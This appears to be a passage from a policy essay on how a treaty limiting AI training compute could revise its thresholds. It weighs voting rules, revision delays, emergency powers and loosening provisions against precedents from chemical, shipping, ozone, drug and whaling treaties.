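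Either government on the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' later draft can block the cut under consensus, any of the ordinary majorities or individual vetoes. If votes were weighted only by compute, the United States could pass or defeat any limit without China's agreement. If a change took effect unless both members objected, the technical staff could impose the cut on the United States as long as China did not object.

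### Deadlock under consensus

Consensus means that no state has to obey a limit it opposed, but it also lets a few states block a decision indefinitely. The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, covers trade in hazardous chemicals. Exporters need the importing country's informed consent to ship a listed chemical, but listing does not ban it. An expert committee checks each chemical against the treaty's criteria, and the parties then decide by consensus whether to list it, with no vote to fall back on.

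The committee has recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, and the World Health Organization considers all forms of asbestos a cause of cancer. Yet the parties failed to list it at each of their ten meetings from 2006 to 2025. Canada, then an exporter, opposed listing until 2012. Russia, Kazakhstan and a few other states that mine or use chrysotile kept objecting. In 2017 a group of African countries proposed allowing a three-quarters vote when consensus failed, but the parties did not adopt it.

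The Stockholm Convention, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, lets three-quarters of the parties voting list a chemical if they cannot reach consensus. In May 2015 the parties to the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions met in Geneva. Over India's objection, the Stockholm parties listed pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, by 94 votes to 2 with 8 abstentions. The Rotterdam parties, who had no such vote to fall back on, again failed to list chrysotile.

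The possibility of losing a vote can also push governments to compromise, as it may have done under the Montreal Protocol and in the 2019 talks on Novichok agents. If it could not be outvoted, the United States could hold the limit at 10^24 FLOP without offering anything in return.

### Weighting votes by compute

Weighted voting would give the most say to the states that a compute limit constrains most, which might make them more willing to ratify the treaty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

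A state with a share w of the world's compute can block any decision that needs the support of states holding more than 1 − w of that compute. The United States could therefore block a decision alone if the rule required more than 28% of compute, and China only if it required more than 90%. Under a requirement of half, a tenfold cut in the limit would fail if the United States opposed it but could pass if China did, so China would have little reason to accept the rule.

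Changing the required percentage does not solve this. The United States could meet a two-thirds requirement alone. To reach three-quarters, it would need partners with another 3%, and the European Union would be enough if its share is about 5%, the figure given in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times. A 25% requirement would remove the American veto, but the other parties would need nearly all of their combined 28% to meet it. Negotiators could instead cap any one state's weight, but that would weaken the link between votes and compute that was supposed to attract the largest powers.

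The shares also depend on what officials count. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. Counting by ownership, it found that Chinese companies held just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which it separately estimated at roughly a third of China's total.

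Counting by owner would also move votes from the country where a data centre stands to the country where its owner is based. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If one of them built a data centre in France, counting by owner would add the chips to the American vote rather than the French one.

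If votes were weighted by each state's compute and officials updated the weights regularly, states could gain votes by buying more chips or by declaring chips they might otherwise hide. Fixing the weights when the treaty is signed would remove both incentives, but the votes would gradually stop matching the distribution of compute. The Montreal Protocol's parties stopped weighting votes by consumption within three years.

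### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Under tacit acceptance, governments adopt a change and then have a fixed time to object. The change takes effect unless enough of them object. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has used this procedure for about 50 years. Its early conventions instead usually required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment. According to IMO, this meant that amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force, and the delays were long.

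MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, lets parties vote on changes, block them collectively or opt out individually. Under Article 16, reproduced in acts.co.za's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a change to a technical annex. The change counts as accepted after at least ten months, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties that together hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Six months later it binds every party except those that have rejected it or declared that they must approve it expressly.

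Most changes pass this way with little objection. University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records one that took effect in August 2005, and its *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978* records another scheduled to take effect in March 2016. Too few parties objected to block either.

If a treaty applied the tonnage test to AI compute, the United States could block the tenfold cut by itself, because it has 72% of the compute. In shipping, governments need a coalition to block a change under this test, because no country's merchant fleet comes close to half of the world's tonnage. If the treaty kept only the one-third test, the United States would need four allies on a council of 15 to block the cut.

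### The postponed net-zero rules

Tacit acceptance did not keep the IMO's most ambitious climate measure, the Net-Zero Framework, from being delayed. The framework would have required ships to use progressively cleaner fuel and charged those that missed the targets. In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. They planned to adopt it in October as an amendment to MARPOL's annex on air pollution.

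At the October session the United States asked for explicit acceptance instead, which Article 16 lets the committee choose when it adopts a change. The framework would then have taken effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage, had accepted it. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States justified the slower procedure by pointing to divisions among governments and accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate.

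Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, but China, which had backed the framework the day before, appeared to favour the American request. Lloyd's List also quotes the IMO's website, which says most amendments adopted by explicit acceptance never entered into force.

The choice of acceptance procedure also affected the dates in the text. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the international shipping association BIMCO, explains that the drafters had assumed tacit acceptance and set dates beginning immediately after the 16 months that procedure takes. If governments had taken longer to accept the framework explicitly, the start dates of some requirements could have passed before they became law. A schedule of falling compute limits would have the same problem if nobody knew when the decision to adopt it would take effect.

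The committee never voted on the American request. After Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, governments postponed the session for a year by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Lloyd's List, *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?*). A simple majority was enough to delay the framework, although adopting it required two-thirds. ENGINE, a trade publication, reports that only the 108 parties to the air pollution annex could vote on the framework, so at least 19 of the 127 states that took part in the vote to adjourn had no right to vote on the framework.

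The Trump administration also threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, and in March 2026 it asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Some governments nevertheless returned to the framework. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports that at talks that spring, 59 countries supported it as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it.

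These were statements of position, but a vote with the same numbers would have fallen well short of two-thirds. Even after adoption, 36 parties to the annex could have blocked the framework by objecting, so its opponents may have had enough support to stop it at either stage.

In early December 2026 the committee ended its next session without a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that governments instead agreed on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice.

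Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the framework. The outline would begin with one set of emissions targets instead of two, and it does not give the new figures. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) explains that governments must circulate any substantive change for six months before adopting it. The dispute over acceptance could also return, because the committee decides how an amendment will be accepted only when it adopts the amendment.

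The United States had no formal veto, but it and its allies succeeded because tacit acceptance speeds up only what happens after adoption. A compute treaty could make the same tactics harder by fixing the acceptance procedure in its main text, so that opponents could not reopen it during a vote. It could also reserve procedural votes for the parties that the new limit would bind, and require as large a majority to postpone a cut as to adopt one. These rules would not stop a powerful state from threatening smaller ones. A secret ballot would make such threats less effective, but citizens would not know how their government had voted.

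### Opt-outs from chemical and health rules

An opt-out lets a single party escape a change even after enough governments have adopted it. Under the Stockholm Convention, each party has one year to reject a new listing of a chemical. When it joins, a government can also choose an opt-in, under which new listings bind it only if it ratifies them. China, India and Russia are among those that did so. When India lost the 2015 vote on pentachlorophenol, it therefore took on no new duty.

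Under the Stockholm Convention, parties that have chosen to be bound by new listings only once they ratify them can fall years behind the others. The nine chemicals added in May 2009 became binding on most parties in August 2010, but on China only in March 2014. India's cabinet approved the ratification of seven additions in October 2020, more than 11 years after some of them were listed. But governments that can decide later whether to be bound have less reason to obstruct a listing, and the parties have added chemicals at every regular conference since 2009. The Rotterdam Convention does not give governments this choice, which may be one reason opponents of listing chrysotile there have held out for so long.

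The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to disease outbreaks, let countries opt out of amendments. In June 2024 the WHO's members adopted a set of amendments by consensus, after negotiations that included the Biden administration. The Trump administration rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September, while the United States stayed under the earlier version.

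A long objection period gives a new government the chance to reject what its predecessor negotiated. Shortening the period from ten months to two or three would make this less likely, though legislatures would have less time to examine the revised limits.

Holdouts weaken these treaties but don't make them useless. If India keeps using a chemical that other countries have given up, the total amount in the environment still falls. If the United States follows older health rules, other governments can still warn one another about an outbreak under the new ones. Even the moratorium on commercial whaling has spared many whales, although Norway objected and still hunts them.

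### Opt-outs from a compute limit

An opt-out from the tenfold cut would let the United States keep training at 10^24 FLOP while every other party was limited to 10^23. At g = 3, that advantage equals about two years of progress in training methods. China would then have a strong reason to opt out too, and if it did, the new limit would not apply in the two countries that together have about 82% of the world's AI compute.

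Other governments would have few ways to limit the damage if a state opted out of an amendment. Under MARPOL, a state that declines an amendment is treated as a non-party for that amendment, and parties must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than others. Its ships can therefore still be inspected under the new rule when they enter foreign ports. But a training run in an American data centre does not have to cross a border, and denying new chips to a state that opted out would do little about those already installed.

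Small states could also undermine the limits. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and by Epoch AI's count that is only about one in every 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips. A country with almost no weight in a compute-based vote could opt out and rent its data centres to foreign companies for runs that their own governments had banned, much as some countries attract shipowners with lenient rules.

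A state that cannot opt out of a cut may leave the treaty instead. If the United States withdrew to avoid the cut, it would escape both the old limit and the inspections, whereas an opt-out would still hold it to the old limit of 10^24 FLOP. How much this helps depends on why the council wanted the cut. If the council was adding a safety margin because progress is uncertain, a temporary opt-out might be tolerable. But if a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP had just failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the opt-out would permit the kind of training run the treaty is meant to prevent.

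Giving the United States and China each a veto over changes to the prohibition threshold would probably be safer than letting every party opt out of them. A veto keeps both powers under the same limit, so neither can lawfully train with ten times as much compute as the other. The other council members could decide by majority, and if neither power vetoed a new limit they adopted, it would bind every party. Many governments would resent the veto, and Russia, Britain and France might demand one too. But without it, a majority that outvoted the United States or China would still depend on that country choosing to comply.

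If the treaty also scheduled automatic yearly cuts, a single veto would not freeze the limit. For example, if the schedule called for a threefold cut and the United States vetoed a tenfold one, the limit would still fall to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The United States could stop the scheduled cut only by getting China to agree or by leaving the treaty.

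## How long a revision takes and what emergency powers add

Whatever voting rule a treaty uses, training methods keep improving while governments decide. If a new limit binds d days after officials calculate and propose it, it is already too loose by a factor of

g^(d/365)

Officials can allow for the delay in their calculation, but only if they know how long it will be.

### Delay under existing procedures

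The Montreal Protocol requires six months' notice of a proposed adjustment and normally another six months before it binds, as UNEP's *Article 2* sets out. A compute limit revised this way would take effect about a year after it was proposed and, with g at 6, would by then be six times too loose. If officials proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, developers could stay within it when it took effect and still reach capabilities that had required 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal.

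The actual delay is longer because the UN takes time to notify the parties of a decision. It sent notice 60 days after the parties adopted the December 1995 adjustments, according to the Marine Mammal Commission, and at least 42 days after they adopted the November 2018 adjustments, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). IISD (2008) reported that the September 2007 adjustments took almost eight months to become binding. Including the notice period before the meeting, a change takes 13 or 14 months.

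The steps in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* add up to 420 days. The first two ran at the same time for the Novichok proposals, so an unopposed change takes about 360 days. Russia's objection to the joint proposal added about 240 days. At g = 6, that delay alone would make a compute limit more than three times looser.

The table shows how many times too loose a limit would be when it took effect. The MARPOL row adds six months' circulation to the 16 months that tacit acceptance takes. The last row counts only the time from adoption to entry into force on 1 January 2019, the date given in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

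| Procedure | Delay | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment, normal minimum | 12 months | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Montreal adjustment, 1995 | About 14 months | 3.6 | 8 | 25 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, no objection | 360 days | 3 | 5.9 | 15 |
| Joint Novichok proposal | 600 days | 6.1 | 19 | 95 |
| MARPOL, tacit acceptance | 22 months | 7.5 | 27 | 160 |
| Kigali Amendment | 808 days | 11 | 53 | 460 |

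At g = 16, the MARPOL procedure would lose more than the hundredfold gap between the monitoring and prohibition thresholds in MIRI's drafts.

Some of these waits are optional, since the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both allow a different starting date. In 1995 the Montreal parties chose a later date, 1 January 1997, for the new weight of methyl bromide. If a compute treaty allowed 30 days each for notice, objections and entry into force, the limit would be too loose by a factor of 1.3 at g = 3, 1.6 at g = 6 and 2 at g = 16.

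MIRI's drafts require no fixed notice or waiting period for technical changes. Under the book draft, the council could adopt a new limit a day after receiving it. Governments would have hardly any time to check the calculation, and a council member that needed more time might vote against the change. A delay of a month or two does little harm by comparison, unless methods have suddenly improved.

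### How often to review the limits

A limit keeps getting looser until its replacement takes effect. If officials propose a new limit every I years and each one takes D years to bind, the old limit is loosest just before the change, by a factor of

g^(I + D)

| Review interval and delay | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, with a 12-month delay | 9 | 36 | 256 |
| Every three months, with a 12-month delay | 3.9 | 9.4 | 32 |
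| Yearly, with a three-month delay | 3.9 | 9.4 | 32 |
| Every three months, with a three-month delay | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 |

If governments insist on a year to consider each change, they can still recover much of the loss by starting a new proposal every three months, before the previous one takes effect.

Miotti's proposed treaty requires the parties to review the prohibition threshold at least once a year, and a second article has them discuss changes to both thresholds at a yearly conference. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review a threshold at least every couple of months. Such frequent reviews need not change the limit each time, and a treaty could require a new number only when the evidence had changed by more than a set amount.

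Frequent changes make planning difficult for developers. At g = 6, quarterly cuts would lower the limit to about 41% of its starting value in six months, which is how long a large training run can take. A developer would have to plan a much smaller run than the current limit allowed, or risk stopping halfway. The treaty could instead let an approved run finish under the limit that applied when it began. For a six-month run at g = 6, that would multiply the looseness by at most 2.4.

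The limit on cluster size needs a longer interval between revisions. Scher and colleagues give governments 120 days at the start of the treaty to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. If officials lowered the limit every three months and owners had the same 120 days, each round of moves would begin before the last had ended. A yearly cut that allowed for the coming year's progress would be easier to carry out, although it would bring small owners under inspection sooner.

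### Thirty days without council approval

Both MIRI drafts let the Director-General immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts 30 days and then needs the Executive Council's approval. Neither draft defines a security risk or requires a second official to agree that one exists.

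The council can remove a Director-General who misuses this power. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a two-thirds vote to do so. The later draft requires consensus, so either the United States or China could keep in office a Director-General the other wanted to dismiss.

Miotti's treaty has no emergency power to change the thresholds. It does require each state to prepare and regularly test a plan for stopping dangerous development, for example by halting a training run or cutting off access to a finished model. States need such plans to stop a run in time, whoever sets the limit. But if a breakthrough made runs below the limit dangerous, the parties might have to wait up to a year for the next conference to lower it, unless they relied on the treaty's separate ban on "highly dangerous" AI.

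### Provisional control of drugs

Under the UN drug conventions, temporary controls last until a decision is made instead of for a fixed number of days. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 lets a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) notify the UN Secretary-General that an unlisted substance may need control. The Secretary-General passes the evidence to the parties and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states. While the WHO assesses the substance, the commission may require every party to apply the controls for Schedule I, one of the convention's lists of drugs. After the WHO reports, the commission decides whether to list the substance.

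A separate 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, such as LSD and amphetamines, is weaker. It only requires the parties to consider whether to apply controls provisionally, so each government can decide for itself.

A commission of states acts more slowly than a single official, but its provisional controls can last until the ordinary procedure ends. The 30-day emergency limits in MIRI's proposal last long enough only because the proposed councils can adopt a permanent change quickly. If a compute treaty copied the Montreal Protocol's timetable, a 30-day emergency limit would expire about 11 months before a permanent one could replace it.

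Temporary controls can also last much longer than planned. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration placed a whole class of chemical variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, under its strictest controls for two years. The law allowed the government to extend such an order once, by up to a year, while it worked on a permanent decision. But Congress extended the controls several times and made them permanent only in July 2025, more than seven years after the original order.

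### A tenfold breakthrough

Suppose researchers outside the treaty publish a training method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold. That equals about two years of ordinary progress at g = 3, or ten months at g = 16. If governments took a year to lower the limit and g was 6 during that year, the old limit would be 60 times too loose by the end.

The Director-General could use the emergency power to lower the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 on the day the method appeared. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, lowering the monitoring threshold is more urgent. Officials could keep the method out of declared runs by leaving it off the list of approved techniques, but a run just under 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and with the method it could match what had taken 10^23.

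The book draft has no list of approved techniques, so the prohibition threshold matters just as much there. A developer that has reported a run can treat 30 days without a reply from the agency as approval. The agency can extend that period, but officials dealing with a breakthrough would have to remember to extend it for every pending run.

The emergency power would be of little use for hardware. To keep pace with the method, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6. The drafts give governments 120 days to move the original, larger clusters to declared facilities, so owners of small clusters could not all move theirs in 30 days. Parties must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, except in an emergency. A more practical emergency rule would order owners to declare their chips and leave them in place until the council decided what to do.

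The Director-General also could not withdraw a published method. A wider definition of restricted research might stop laboratories in member states from improving the method, but people elsewhere could continue to improve it.

### A false alarm

Now suppose that the method's saving disappears in larger models. During the emergency, developers would have to stop runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A developer using 1,000 H100s would lose up to 720,000 chip-hours. After 30 days the old limits would return without a vote, so no government could keep the emergency limits in force by refusing to admit the mistake.

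Thirty days is long enough for a first check, because the treaty body could finish a reference run in about a week if it got the method's code immediately and had chips already set aside for testing.

Some effects of a false alarm would outlast it. Developers of runs between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would have had to show officials their code and data, and nothing could undo that disclosure.

How sure the Director-General should be before acting depends on the cost of each mistake. If ignoring a real breakthrough would do k times as much harm as a needless 30-day halt, the Director-General should act when the probability that the report is true exceeds

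1 / (1 + k)

With k at 9, the threshold is 10%. A Director-General who acted whenever the chance was just above 10% would be wrong almost nine times in ten, and governments might comply more slowly after a few false alarms.

### Training runs already under way

Neither draft specifies what happens to a run that began lawfully under the old limit. Suppose a developer has used 3 × 10^23 FLOP of a planned 5 × 10^23 when the prohibition threshold drops to 10^23. Article IV requires a party to report and halt any run it discovers above the threshold, and makes no exception for runs that were legal when they started.

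The partly trained model would still exist, and it would already have received three times as much training as the new limit allowed. Someone who copied it could perform the remaining 2 × 10^23 FLOP on 16 unmonitored H100s in about 146 days. An emergency order should therefore require inspectors to secure the saved copies as well as stop the chips. The drafts already let officials request copies from monitored runs.

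Developers must report a run above the monitoring threshold before it begins. They cannot do this if the threshold is lowered during a run that had been too small to report, so the treaty could give them a few days to report it.

A halted run might also stay halted after the emergency limit expired, because Article IV allows it to resume only with the technical body's approval. Under the later draft, either the United States or China could veto that approval. Drafters who wanted the halt to be temporary would have to let the run resume automatically when the old limit returned.

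Officials can also stop runs without setting a new threshold. If monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, they can pause one run or a whole class of runs until they judge it safe to continue. This power has no 30-day limit, but the evidence must come from monitoring, so a published paper would not be enough.

### Day 31

Suppose the breakthrough is real, the United States wants to keep the lower limit, and China withholds its approval. Under the later draft, the cut lapses and the prohibition threshold returns to 10^24 FLOP, even though both governments now know how to get ten times as much from that amount of compute. Under the book draft, China has one vote among 15 and needs allies to end the emergency limit.

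China might be able to veto an emergency change before day 31. Each council member's general veto under the later draft seems to cover emergency changes too. But the emergency clause mentions a veto only for the period after 30 days, so it may instead protect the change until then. If the general veto applies from the start, the Director-General can still act immediately, but either government can cancel the order as soon as it is issued.

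Keeping the emergency limit until both governments agreed to end it would cause the opposite problem, because either one could make a false alarm permanent. A better rule would bar vetoes for the first 30 days and let either government extend the limit once, for perhaps 60 days. Any further extension would require both to agree. A government could still use the extension to delay a rival's training run, but its own developers would be under the same limit.

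Neither draft expressly stops the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. The requirement for council approval implies that an identical order would be invalid, but a Director-General could replace a limit of 10^23 FLOP with one of 9 × 10^22 and call it a new change. Twelve consecutive orders of this kind would keep an emergency limit in place for almost a year without a council vote. The treaty could prevent this by allowing the Director-General to change the same threshold again only on the basis of evidence the council has not already considered.

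## Power to tighten only, or to loosen as well

Governments have mostly used the revision procedures described so far to tighten controls. A compute treaty must also specify whether its revision body may loosen its limits. A body with one-way power could lower the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP but could not raise it again, while a body with two-way power could do both. States can always amend a treaty if they all agree, so in practice, loosening the limits under a one-way power would require an amendment.

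Several designs lie between the two. The table shows how a limit that the body had cut to 10^23 FLOP could return to 10^24 under each.

| Design | How the limit could rise again |
|---|---|
| Same vote both ways | The majority that can cut the limit can also restore it |
| Harder vote for loosening | A larger majority agrees, such as 12 of 15 council members including the United States and China |
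| Loosening only by amendment | The parties amend the treaty |
| Exemptions for named uses | The limit stays at 10^23, but approved projects may exceed it |
| Limits that expire | The old limit returns on a set date unless the body renews the cut |

Requiring an amendment to raise the limit offers more protection under the book draft than under Scher and colleagues' later version. Under the book draft, a single party could block the increase by rejecting the amendment. In the later version, only the United States and China decide on amendments, so the requirement would add almost nothing to the veto each already has.

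### The case for a one-way power

Researchers rarely forget a better training method, so the compute needed for a given capability falls over time and almost never rises. A body that only wants to hold capability steady has no routine reason to raise the limit.

The revision body will face pressure to raise limits. A company profits from a larger model immediately, while everyone bears the risk, and a government that suspects a rival of cheating will want room to catch up. France pressed the European Commission to update its threshold, and the United States relaxed its chip controls while weighing sales against security. If the revision body has no power to raise a limit, lobbying it for an increase is pointless.

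Raising the limit by mistake is also usually harder to undo than lowering it by mistake. Suppose the body raised the limit to 10^25 FLOP and reversed itself two weeks later. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could have finished a run of that size in about 12 days, and lowering the limit would not delete copies of the trained model. A limit that is too strict mostly delays benefits, though some of that loss is permanent, for instance if patients die waiting for a drug.

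A power only to tighten the limit does not prevent loosening in practice, because a fixed compute limit permits more capable models every year. A government that wants a looser limit only has to block cuts. Such a power is therefore of little use without an automatic reduction schedule.

### The case against

The usual objection is that errors become permanent. For a compute limit this is only partly true, because officials can correct an excessive cut by leaving the limit alone while efficiency catches up. If they set the limit e times too low, the correction takes

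ln(e) / ln(g) years

A limit set ten times too low would become right after 2.1 years at g = 3, but only after 5.1 years at g = 1.57, the rate Patel and Han measured. If research controls stopped methods from improving, the limit would stay too low indefinitely. A power to raise the limit is therefore more important when those controls work well.

A power only to tighten limits could also lead to fewer cuts. A government that cannot reverse a cut will demand stronger evidence before approving it, and some governments may refuse to join. By contrast, governments can tolerate a sudden cut under the emergency powers in MIRI's drafts because it lapses after 30 days.

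Better safety methods could also justify larger training runs. Scher and colleagues intend their restrictions to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. If those conditions were met and the treaty included no practical way to loosen its limits, states would have a good reason to leave it.

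### Consensus blocks changes in both directions

Scher and colleagues count on the Executive Council's consensus rule to resist short-term pressure to weaken the thresholds. But requiring consensus also lets either the United States or China block lower thresholds, and during a deadlock the limit weakens as training methods improve.

The drafters could let scheduled cuts take effect without a vote and require both governments to agree to any increase. They should also restrict the Director-General's emergency power to lowering thresholds. The November draft does not specify whether this power is for raising or lowering them, so a Director-General who feared that a country outside the treaty was pulling ahead could try to raise the limit for 30 days, which is long enough to train a model.

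### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

If the treaty allows the limit to rise, the parties need a way to decide when. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this question for a compute cap like MIRI's. He calls an event that triggers a higher limit a "relaxation condition" and expects gradual increases rather than a single repeal. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have joined and cannot switch off one another's chips.

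Finke looked for precedents in the START, Washington Naval and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They deal mainly with states that want to leave before then, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

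Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the risks have been dealt with, even if companies try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Precedent means earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

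| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
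| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are Finke's judgements. Some of the high marks for verifiability look generous, since he acknowledges that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit low could cause incidents on purpose.

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition Finke grades high for accuracy. It is also difficult to define. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had raised its limit after the first result, developers could have started larger training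 runs before the second.

Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The parties would need to agree to them. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, and a member should have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

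The plan spares negotiators from having to define safe AI before they sign. Its weakness is the deadline, because a government that wanted larger runs could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. Finke also recognizes that developers who expected a time limit to lapse could use the intervening time to prepare for the lapse. A safer default would keep the existing limit and its scheduled cuts in force until the parties accepted the conditions. The cuts would matter even during the first five years, since at g = 3 a fixed limit would become 243 times looser over that period.

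### The whaling moratorium

Whaling governments also adopted a strict limit and left the terms for relaxing it until later. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), three-quarters of the members voting can change the Schedule, the annex that contains catch limits, to allow either more whaling or less. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The measure passed by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, one vote more than it needed.

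With the decision, the International Whaling Commission promised that by 1990 at the latest it would assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the zero limits, but it did not promise to end them. The promise is still in the commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018).

According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, its scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits for plentiful stocks. In July 1992 a compromise kept the whaling ban in place until the following April but seemed to bring its end closer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). The commission accepted the scientists' method, but members wanted an inspection scheme before any hunting resumed. From 1994 they negotiated over observers, DNA records and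 who would pay. Some governments also objected to linking the scheme to ending the ban.

In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the ban. It needed 39 votes and received 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. The talks reached an impasse the next year. By then the members disagreed about whether commercial whaling was acceptable at all, which no estimate of whale numbers could settle.

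The states that wanted to hunt whales avoided the moratorium in other ways. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union had objected to the 1982 decision in time to be exempt from it. Peru soon withdrew its objection, but Norway and Russia never did, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the whaling commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, which 18 governments protested.

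Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, under American pressure over fishing rights. The period for objecting had long passed, so it could not object again. After another proposal failed by 41 votes to 27 in September 2018, Japan announced that it would leave. The convention allows a member to withdraw on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, and it ended its research whaling in the Antarctic.

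The convention requires a three-quarters vote both to tighten limits and to loosen them. That requirement has protected the zero limits for four decades, but it also nearly stopped the moratorium from passing, so a compute treaty might require so large a majority only for loosening. The moratorium also shows why a government might refuse a cut it cannot undo, even if others promise a review. The commission's members had never agreed what evidence would be enough to lift the ban, so opponents of lifting it could keep asking for more.

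Departures would do far more damage to a compute treaty than to the whaling convention. Most whales remained protected after Japan withdrew, but if the United States left to train larger models, China would have little reason to stay. The parties should therefore agree on at least the main tests for relaxing the limits before they sign, even if experts fill in the details later.

### Exemptions for methyl bromide

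Under the Montreal Protocol, the limit on methyl bromide in industrial countries fell to zero in 2005, but the parties could still exempt "critical" uses. An applicant had to show that losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt a market, that no technically and economically feasible alternative existed, and that research into alternatives was under way. A technical committee reviewed the requests, and the parties approved an amount for each year.

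The United States received the largest exemptions, mainly for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes.

| Year | US exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

In 2004, new supplies were limited to 30% of the baseline. American growers were allowed to use more than that in 2005, the first year of the ban, although some of the 2005 exemption came from stockpiles. The size of the exemptions caused a dispute that reached the American courts. But the exempted amounts then fell almost every year as alternatives improved, and the United States requested none for its growers after 2016.

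A second exemption in the Protocol, for methyl bromide used to kill pests in goods before shipment, has no quantity limit and, by contrast, never has to be renewed. Worldwide use under it stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for about two decades. The lack of an expiry date removed one source of pressure to find alternatives, though exporters also needed the treatment to meet other countries' import rules.

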